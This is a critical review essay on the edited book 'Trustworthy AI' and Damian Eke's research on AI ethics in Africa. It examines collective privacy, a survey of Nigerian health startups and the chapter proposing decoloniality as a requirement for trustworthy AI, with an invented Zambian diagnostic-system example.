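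Privacy is the clearest test of this view. According to the editors, the European approach emphasises the individual, whereas in Africa solidarity and collective privacy would take precedence. Suppose a company wants to train a medical system on health records from one village. If the village has a collective interest in privacy, its members might have to agree as a group as well as individually, because the results could stigmatise all of them. Group consent would add a protection, but if the collective interest takes precedence, the village could also agree to share the records of someone who objects. The editors do not say what should happen then. In a later chapter, Eke and four co-authors call for respect for both individual and collective privacy, which is easier to defend but does not resolve this conflict.

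The editors also expect differences over human agency, because European and African cultures understand autonomy and personhood differently. They say little about what would change in practice. The catalogue description of *Trustworthy AI* says chapter one will examine agency, autonomy and oversight, but the published chapter is a general introduction.

Stahl warns in his foreword that "what works in Cairo may not work in Lagos or Johannesburg", and that what succeeds in a farming area may fail in a city. He recommends treating AI as part of an ecosystem of technology, society, politics and economics, and asks researchers to state where they draw the ecosystem's boundaries and why.

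Given this warning, the editors' generalisations are poorly supported. As evidence, they offer a table of nine African words for trust, with meanings such as dependence, hope, faith and confidence. The English word "trust" can suggest most of these too, so the table does not show that Africans understand trust differently. None of the seven languages it names is from North Africa, so the table is not evidence about Cairo. The editors also overstate the contrast with Europe, since they list solidarity among the values behind the EU guidelines. They make a reasonable case that some communities will give more weight to collective interests than the guidelines do, but someone would have to ask communities to learn which ones do and how much more weight they give.

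Some of the other contributors cover narrower topics. Memunat Ibrahim and two colleagues examine AI safety through road traffic in Nigeria, and Angella Ndaka and her co-authors use Kenya and Ghana to study gender bias. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese computer scientist, doubts that local origin is enough to make AI trustworthy, because data, infrastructure and expertise are scarce. Scopus, a citation database, lists eight citations of the book and four of its introduction, *African Perspectives of Trustworthy AI*.

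### The survey of Nigerian health startups

Chapter 9 of *Trustworthy AI* reports a survey of digital health startups serving Nigeria. Its first author, Ayomide Owoyemi, had worked as a doctor and built digital health products there, and Eke was the last of five authors. The team shared an online questionnaire with owners and managers of such companies through WhatsApp, Twitter, LinkedIn and email. They analysed answers from 16 startups, which had been operating for 27 months on average.

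Nine of the 16 expressed a high level of concern for ethics, and nine anonymised the data they collected. Seven used data to profile customers, two collected data unrelated to health without users' consent, and one sold data to third parties. Four stored their data in Nigeria, seven stored them in the United States, and one respondent was not sure which country they were in. Owoyemi and his co-authors note that Nigerian law restricts transfers of personal data abroad, so these health companies face the same kind of problem as researchers who export brain scans.

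The authors conclude that startups concerned about ethics do not always set up formal arrangements for dealing with it. This is plausible, but their figures conflict. According to the text, half the startups had a person or department responsible for ethics and law. A table gives the counts as five that did and ten that did not, but its percentages fit the reverse.

They also report that startups concerned about ethics were more likely to involve users in design. In the text, they say 69% of the ethically concerned startups did so, but the table appears to show that 69% of the startups that involved users (nine of 13) prioritised ethics. On that reading, all nine ethically concerned startups involved users, compared with four of the other seven. If there were no real link, chance would produce a gap that large in the same direction about one time in sixteen. The result is suggestive, but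 too weak to call an "evident correlation", as they do.

The researchers also used a convenience sample, surveying whoever they could easily reach, and they give no response rate. Managers were describing their own companies' conduct, and those with something to hide had little reason to reply. Only three of the startups used AI, so the survey is mainly about how small health companies handle data. The published results do not cover communal trust or collective privacy, so they cannot confirm the editors' account of either.

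### Responsible AI UK, RAISE and STRATEGIC

Eke's current AI work centres on Responsible AI UK, a programme supported by UK Research and Innovation, the national research funding body. According to the University of Nottingham, he is part of the core research team and works on decoloniality as a principle of trustworthy AI. The 2025 book's editors thank colleagues from the programme, and one of UK Research and Innovation's councils helped fund the book.

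He is also a co-investigator on two related projects. RAISE, funded through Responsible AI UK, covers responsible generative AI in the UK and Africa. STRATEGIC covers ethics reviews of digital health technology in sub-Saharan Africa, and the European Commission funds it through a programme for clinical research partnerships with developing countries. Eke's contributor note in the 2025 book mentions both projects, but neither the note nor his university page gives their dates or results. With STRATEGIC, Eke has returned to the subject of his doctoral thesis in a new setting. The Nigerian survey suggests that much of the technology there comes from young companies outside any university's review system.

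## The case for decoloniality as a requirement of trustworthy AI

Wakunuma (first author), Ogoh, Akintoye and Eke (corresponding author) wrote the final chapter of *Trustworthy AI*. They argue that decoloniality should be an essential requirement for AI in Africa and other regions with long histories of colonial rule.

### Colonialism and what outlasts it

Wakunuma and her co-authors use "colonialism" to mean seizing territory, exploiting its land and labour, and directly controlling its society. Decolonisation is the dismantling of that rule, historically by transferring government to independent nations.

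Coloniality means the patterns of power between coloniser and colonised that continue after independence and still shape culture, labour and knowledge. The authors take this definition from *Decolonial AI* (2020) by Mohamed, Png and Isaac, two of whom worked at the London AI company DeepMind. Decoloniality is the active work of finding and dismantling those patterns.

The authors compare decolonisation to getting a stranger out of a house, and decoloniality to the cleaning, repair and renovation that follow, done to the owners' taste so that if the stranger returns it will only be for a visit. They are therefore not asking Africans to shut out foreign technology. But the comparison assumes that the owners agree on the renovations.

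Their argument has three premises:

1. What makes AI trustworthy varies with the society that uses it.
2. The way companies now build AI shows coloniality, from the mining of minerals to the writing of ethics codes.
3. A system with these features should not count as trustworthy in societies still marked by colonial rule.

They conclude that a system nobody has decolonised "will not and should not be considered trustworthy for any context in Africa".

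### Does trustworthiness depend on place?

The authors begin by comparing American and European requirements. Both include safety, transparency, accountability and fairness, but the authors say the EU leans towards precaution and collective well-being, and the United States towards markets and individual rights. This is hard to reconcile with the book's introduction, which contrasts European individualism with African solidarity. If the EU already prioritises collective well-being, the difference between Europe and Africa is one of degree.

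*Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) provides better evidence from a survey of 157 people who had grown up in 25 African countries and worked in AI, studied it or used it. Many valued communal relations above individual freedom, but respondents' concerns about AI also varied with their country, their education and whether they had moved abroad. Most had links to two workshops on trust and AI, 90% had degrees, and the survey had no comparison group from outside Africa. It supports the idea that social background affects trust, but not that there is a single African view of trust.

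Trust also differs from trustworthiness, as RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. Patients in two countries may want different assurances before they rely on a medical system, but a system that regularly misses tuberculosis is untrustworthy in both. The premise is therefore stronger for requirements such as privacy and consent, which concern relations between people, than for accuracy.

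### Whose values?

The chapter recommends ethical frameworks based on African ideas such as *ubuntu*, *ujamaa* and *umunna*, an Igbo word for a person's paternal kin. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, doubts that *ubuntu* can be the basis for such a framework. He objects that its meaning is unclear and has changed over time, that it belongs mainly to southern Africa, and that a developer cannot tell what "a person is a person through others" implies for product design.

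Yilma also examined the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. Only Benin's contains anything close to *ubuntu*, in a list of concepts that includes peace and solidarity, but it does not use the word. In its separate charter on responsible AI, Egypt presents itself as the first Arab or African country to adhere to the principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

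These findings could also support the case for decoloniality. Effoduh (2026), in *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, argues that African governments and the African Union have adopted foreign models of AI governance with little adaptation to local knowledge and legal traditions. On that view, the absence of *ubuntu* from the strategies is a symptom of coloniality. Yilma thinks it may instead show that the idea is too vague to use or not widely held. The strategies do not record why their drafters left *ubuntu* out, so they cannot settle the question alone.

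Yilma's account of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is harder to reconcile with the chapter's argument. Six of the recommendation's 24 expert drafters came from Africa, and one drafter said a passage on interconnected societies was partly meant to incorporate *ubuntu*. The chapter's only comment on the recommendation is that it does not cover decoloniality.

Communities also disagree among themselves. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes a feminist critique that patriarchal readings of *ubuntu* may reproduce the marginalisation *ubuntu* is supposed to prevent. Working through local organisations does not remove the problem. According to RAi UK's *Responsible AI to Enable Flourishing in and by Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2025), some of these organisations have to navigate centuries-old hierarchies and may not have an interest in challenging them.

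Yilma wants a plural African AI ethics with principles specific enough to apply. *AI4people*, a study of the Ga people of Ghana, moves toward this by drawing ethical principles from a ceremony for newborn children. Wakunuma and her co-authors could accept such a plural ethics with little change to their argument, since they too describe African societies as diverse. They would then have to ask what a particular community values and who gets to speak for it.

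### The objection to decolonisation in general

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò makes a broader criticism in *Against Decolonisation* (2022). He argues that scholars now apply the word "decolonisation" to almost everything, confuse modernity with coloniality, and end up denying Africans' agency. He also warns philosophers against uncritically embracing whatever is indigenous. The same criticisms could be made of the chapter, though Táíwò's book is not about AI.

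The authors reply to part of this by quoting the sociologist Ramón Grosfoguel, who rejects both European and Third World fundamentalism, and by saying that they do not deny the validity of knowledge from the Global North. Their practice is consistent with this, since they build on European and American requirements. They want people who design and use AI in Africa to give priority to African contexts, needs and languages.

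They have no similar reply to the warning about indigenous knowledge. They repeatedly recommend including this knowledge in AI systems but offer no way to tell which of it is sound. In *Is it time to abandon decolonisation?*, a reviewer for African Arguments reads Táíwò's book as a caution against a buzzword, and thinks other meanings of decolonisation are possible and desirable. The chapter's version could be one of these, provided its authors say precisely what it requires.

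### Evidence of coloniality in AI

The chapter's evidence covers six parts of the AI life cycle:

- Companies collect data from African users, often without properly informed consent, and the profits go to the Global North.
- Training data seldom reflect African lives, so systems work less well for Africans. Facial recognition, for example, makes more errors on darker skin.
- A few large companies, mainly in the United States, Europe and China, do most AI research, and strict intellectual property rules make their work hard to adapt.
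- Low-paid workers in countries such as Kenya label data and moderate content.
- AI hardware uses minerals such as cobalt, which some people, including children, mine in dangerous conditions in the Democratic Republic of Congo.
- Ethics codes written in the Global North often ignore African values.

Many of these problems are well documented elsewhere, but some of the chapter's references are wrong. One of the two works it cites for its general claim about colonial patterns is a medical paper on thyroid nodules in children, and its reference for the EU AI Act leads to a regulation on health technology assessment. These look like slips in the reference list.

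A larger problem is that the authors define coloniality as the continuation of colonial power, while most of their evidence shows only a resemblance to it. They say data collection "parallels" colonial extraction and concentrated ownership "mirrors" colonial economies. Congolese mining comes closest to continuity, since foreign companies were already taking minerals from the same region under Belgian rule. China's share of AI fits the definition badly because China never colonised Africa.

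The comparison between data and land has limits too. A company that copies people's data does not deprive them of the original, and joining a social network is unlike losing a farm to an army. Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, accept that the methods and intensity of dispossession have changed, but argue that the underlying drive to acquire resources and extract economic value from them has not. Stefano Calzati, in *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”*, objects that they treat colonialism as if it had a fixed essence and overlook its historical and material roots.

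In February 2025 the same two scholars applied their concept to the US government in *Data colonialism comes home to the US*. If data colonialism can happen to Americans, it cannot by itself explain why Africa needs a requirement that the United States does not.

Labour is a mixed case. A badly paid job may still be better than the alternatives, which explains why people take it but does not make the pay fair. The wrong also does not depend on colonial history, since child labour in a cobalt mine would be just as bad in a country that had never been a colony.

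The colonial comparison gives a reason to look at the six problems together. Some countries supply data, minerals and cheap labour, while others own the products and write the rules. Muldoon and Wu (2023) make a related argument, placing AI production within a "colonial matrix of power" that also marginalises non-Western knowledge. The premise is convincing as a description of who benefits and who bears the burdens, but the claim that colonial rule caused each problem needs more historical evidence than the chapter provides.

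### What the EU's requirements leave out

Much of this already falls under the EU's list. Higher error rates for black faces are a failure of fairness, and collecting data without proper consent is a failure of privacy and data governance. Dangerous mining arguably breaches the requirement to benefit society and the environment. The authors say regulators should enforce transparency, accountability and fairness, all of which are on the list.

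The list includes much less about who owns the data, who profits and who decides what the requirements are. A company could remove every measurable bias from its product and still keep all the data and money. Decoloniality therefore adds something to the list, although much of what it adds could be called economic justice.

The authors name colonialism because, they argue, designers have to understand its history to avoid repeating its biases. This is a good argument for teaching the history but a weaker one for a separate standard. Ethiopia escaped colonial rule apart from a few years of Italian occupation, but Ethiopians have as much interest as Kenyans in fair pay and control of their data.

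The conclusion also combines a prediction that Africans will not trust AI with colonial features and a judgement that such AI does not deserve their trust. The prediction is doubtful. According to RAi UK, the RAISE project found that some African customers preferred language models from outside Africa, while others rejected Western technology as neocolonial. The judgement could still be right, since people sometimes trust things that do not deserve it. But the authors themselves say that African companies rely heavily on foreign chips, software and cloud storage. If any colonial feature disqualified a system, almost no system would count as trustworthy, including those that Africans built, so the requirement works better as a matter of degree.

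### Testing a diagnostic system

The authors say they are not proposing a complete framework, but they do offer developers six critical questions. Suppose a European company has trained a system on European patients to suggest diagnoses from chest X-rays and a questionnaire about symptoms. A hospital in Zambia begins to use it. The answers in this invented case might look like this:

| Question | Possible answer | Would better data fix it? |
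|---|---|---|
| Have the developers considered local languages, beliefs and values? | The questionnaire is only in English and assumes that patients decide alone | Partly, by improving translation |
| Have they considered local data, and do local people own and control the data? | The training images are European, and the company keeps new ones | It would fix accuracy but not ownership |
| Did they use local experts, or help to train some? | Zambian doctors first saw the system on delivery | No |
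| If they mine local resources, do they share the profits fairly? | "Not applicable", because the company buys its chips | No |
| Did the community have a voice? | Nobody consulted patients | No |
| Do local experts and workers receive fair pay? | The hospital does not know who labelled the images | No |

Better data could make a large difference to patients. A system trained where tuberculosis is rare may miss the disease, and it may misread images from older machines. Adding Zambian X-rays to the training data, and testing the system on Zambian patients before doctors rely on it, could reduce both problems.

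Other problems would remain even if the system became highly accurate. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) describes three gaps that the philosopher Cornelius Ewuoso found in the use of opaque medical AI: information does not pass properly between the system, the doctor and the patient; it is unclear who answers for a mistake; and the patient cannot make an informed decision. Explaining the system's output helps but is not enough, especially where religion or family roles influence medical choices. The hospital could also let relatives take part in decisions and name someone responsible for errors. However, a European hospital would face the same three gaps, so some of the problems that better data leaves unsolved are not colonial.

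The example also shows a weakness in the six questions, none of which covers diagnostic accuracy. A local system with well-paid staff could pass all six despite poor accuracy, while a foreign one that saved more lives could fail most of them. The authors avoid this result by adding decoloniality to the usual requirements instead of replacing them, but they do not say what the hospital should do when decoloniality conflicts with those requirements.

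Some of the questions are easy to evade. A company can "consider" local languages in one meeting and change nothing. The mining question covers only those who mine, so it doesn't apply to a software company whose chips depend on Congolese cobalt. Fair pay may also be too low a standard. Adio-Adet Dinika, who studies data work, wants the workers to have more say in how AI is designed and regulated, according to the Digital Constitutionalism Network's *Adio-Adet Dinika, Ph.D, on “The African Innovators Series”* (2026).

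The authors suggest assessing decoloniality through impact studies, audits, certification, public consultation and measures of diversity in datasets and teams. They accept that the diversity measures could become a box-ticking exercise. RAi UK found that smaller organisations often lack the money and expertise for compliance audits, so certification could also favour the large foreign companies it was meant to restrain.

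The authors also recommend that countries store, process and own the data collected within their borders. In Zambia this would limit the company's power over patients' X-rays, but it could increase the government's. The authors say little about this danger in the chapter, although Eke and Wakunuma had described government misuse of facial recognition in their first book. *Decolonial critique in AI policy-making and policy analysis* (2024) argues that decolonial thinking should lead to a more critical account of the state.

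### The Nottingham workshop and later work

Before the book came out, Eke and Gisela Reyes Cruz, another Responsible AI UK researcher, ran a workshop on these questions at Nottingham on 9 May 2024. It opened with a lecture by Patrice Haynes, a philosopher at the university, who described decolonisation as reclaiming identity, agency and sovereignty. She gave examples from education and cultural heritage, where people had asked for a broader range of perspectives, not the removal of European ones.

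Two groups then discussed what decolonising AI means, why it matters and how to do it. In *Decolonising AI*, their report on the day, Eke and Reyes Cruz write that the participants saw it as an active process. Some thought AI made for a society should contain all of that society's relevant values. Participants also wanted people in the Global South to own the data and natural resources taken from there for AI. They considered decolonisation necessary for global justice and wanted room for several perspectives rather than a single universal one.

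Both groups called for collaboration between policymakers, industry, academics and citizens from North and South. Participants also asked for a toolkit for training, and for ways to check whether a system meets decolonial requirements. The chapter's six questions partly meet the second request. The report names eight participants and describes little disagreement, so it is useful as a record of ideas but not as evidence of what African communities want.

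Eke's later work on RAISE covers the practical side of such tools, though its subject is responsible AI in general. In *Responsible Generative AI for SMEs in UK and Africa*, Ochang, Eke and colleagues (2025) report on a workshop about guidelines for small companies. Participants found the tools they tried useful but wanted to save their progress and return to earlier answers. They also asked for a scoring system to show which issues to address at each stage of development. The chapter's questions have no scores or order of priority, so a company that failed several of them would not know where to start.
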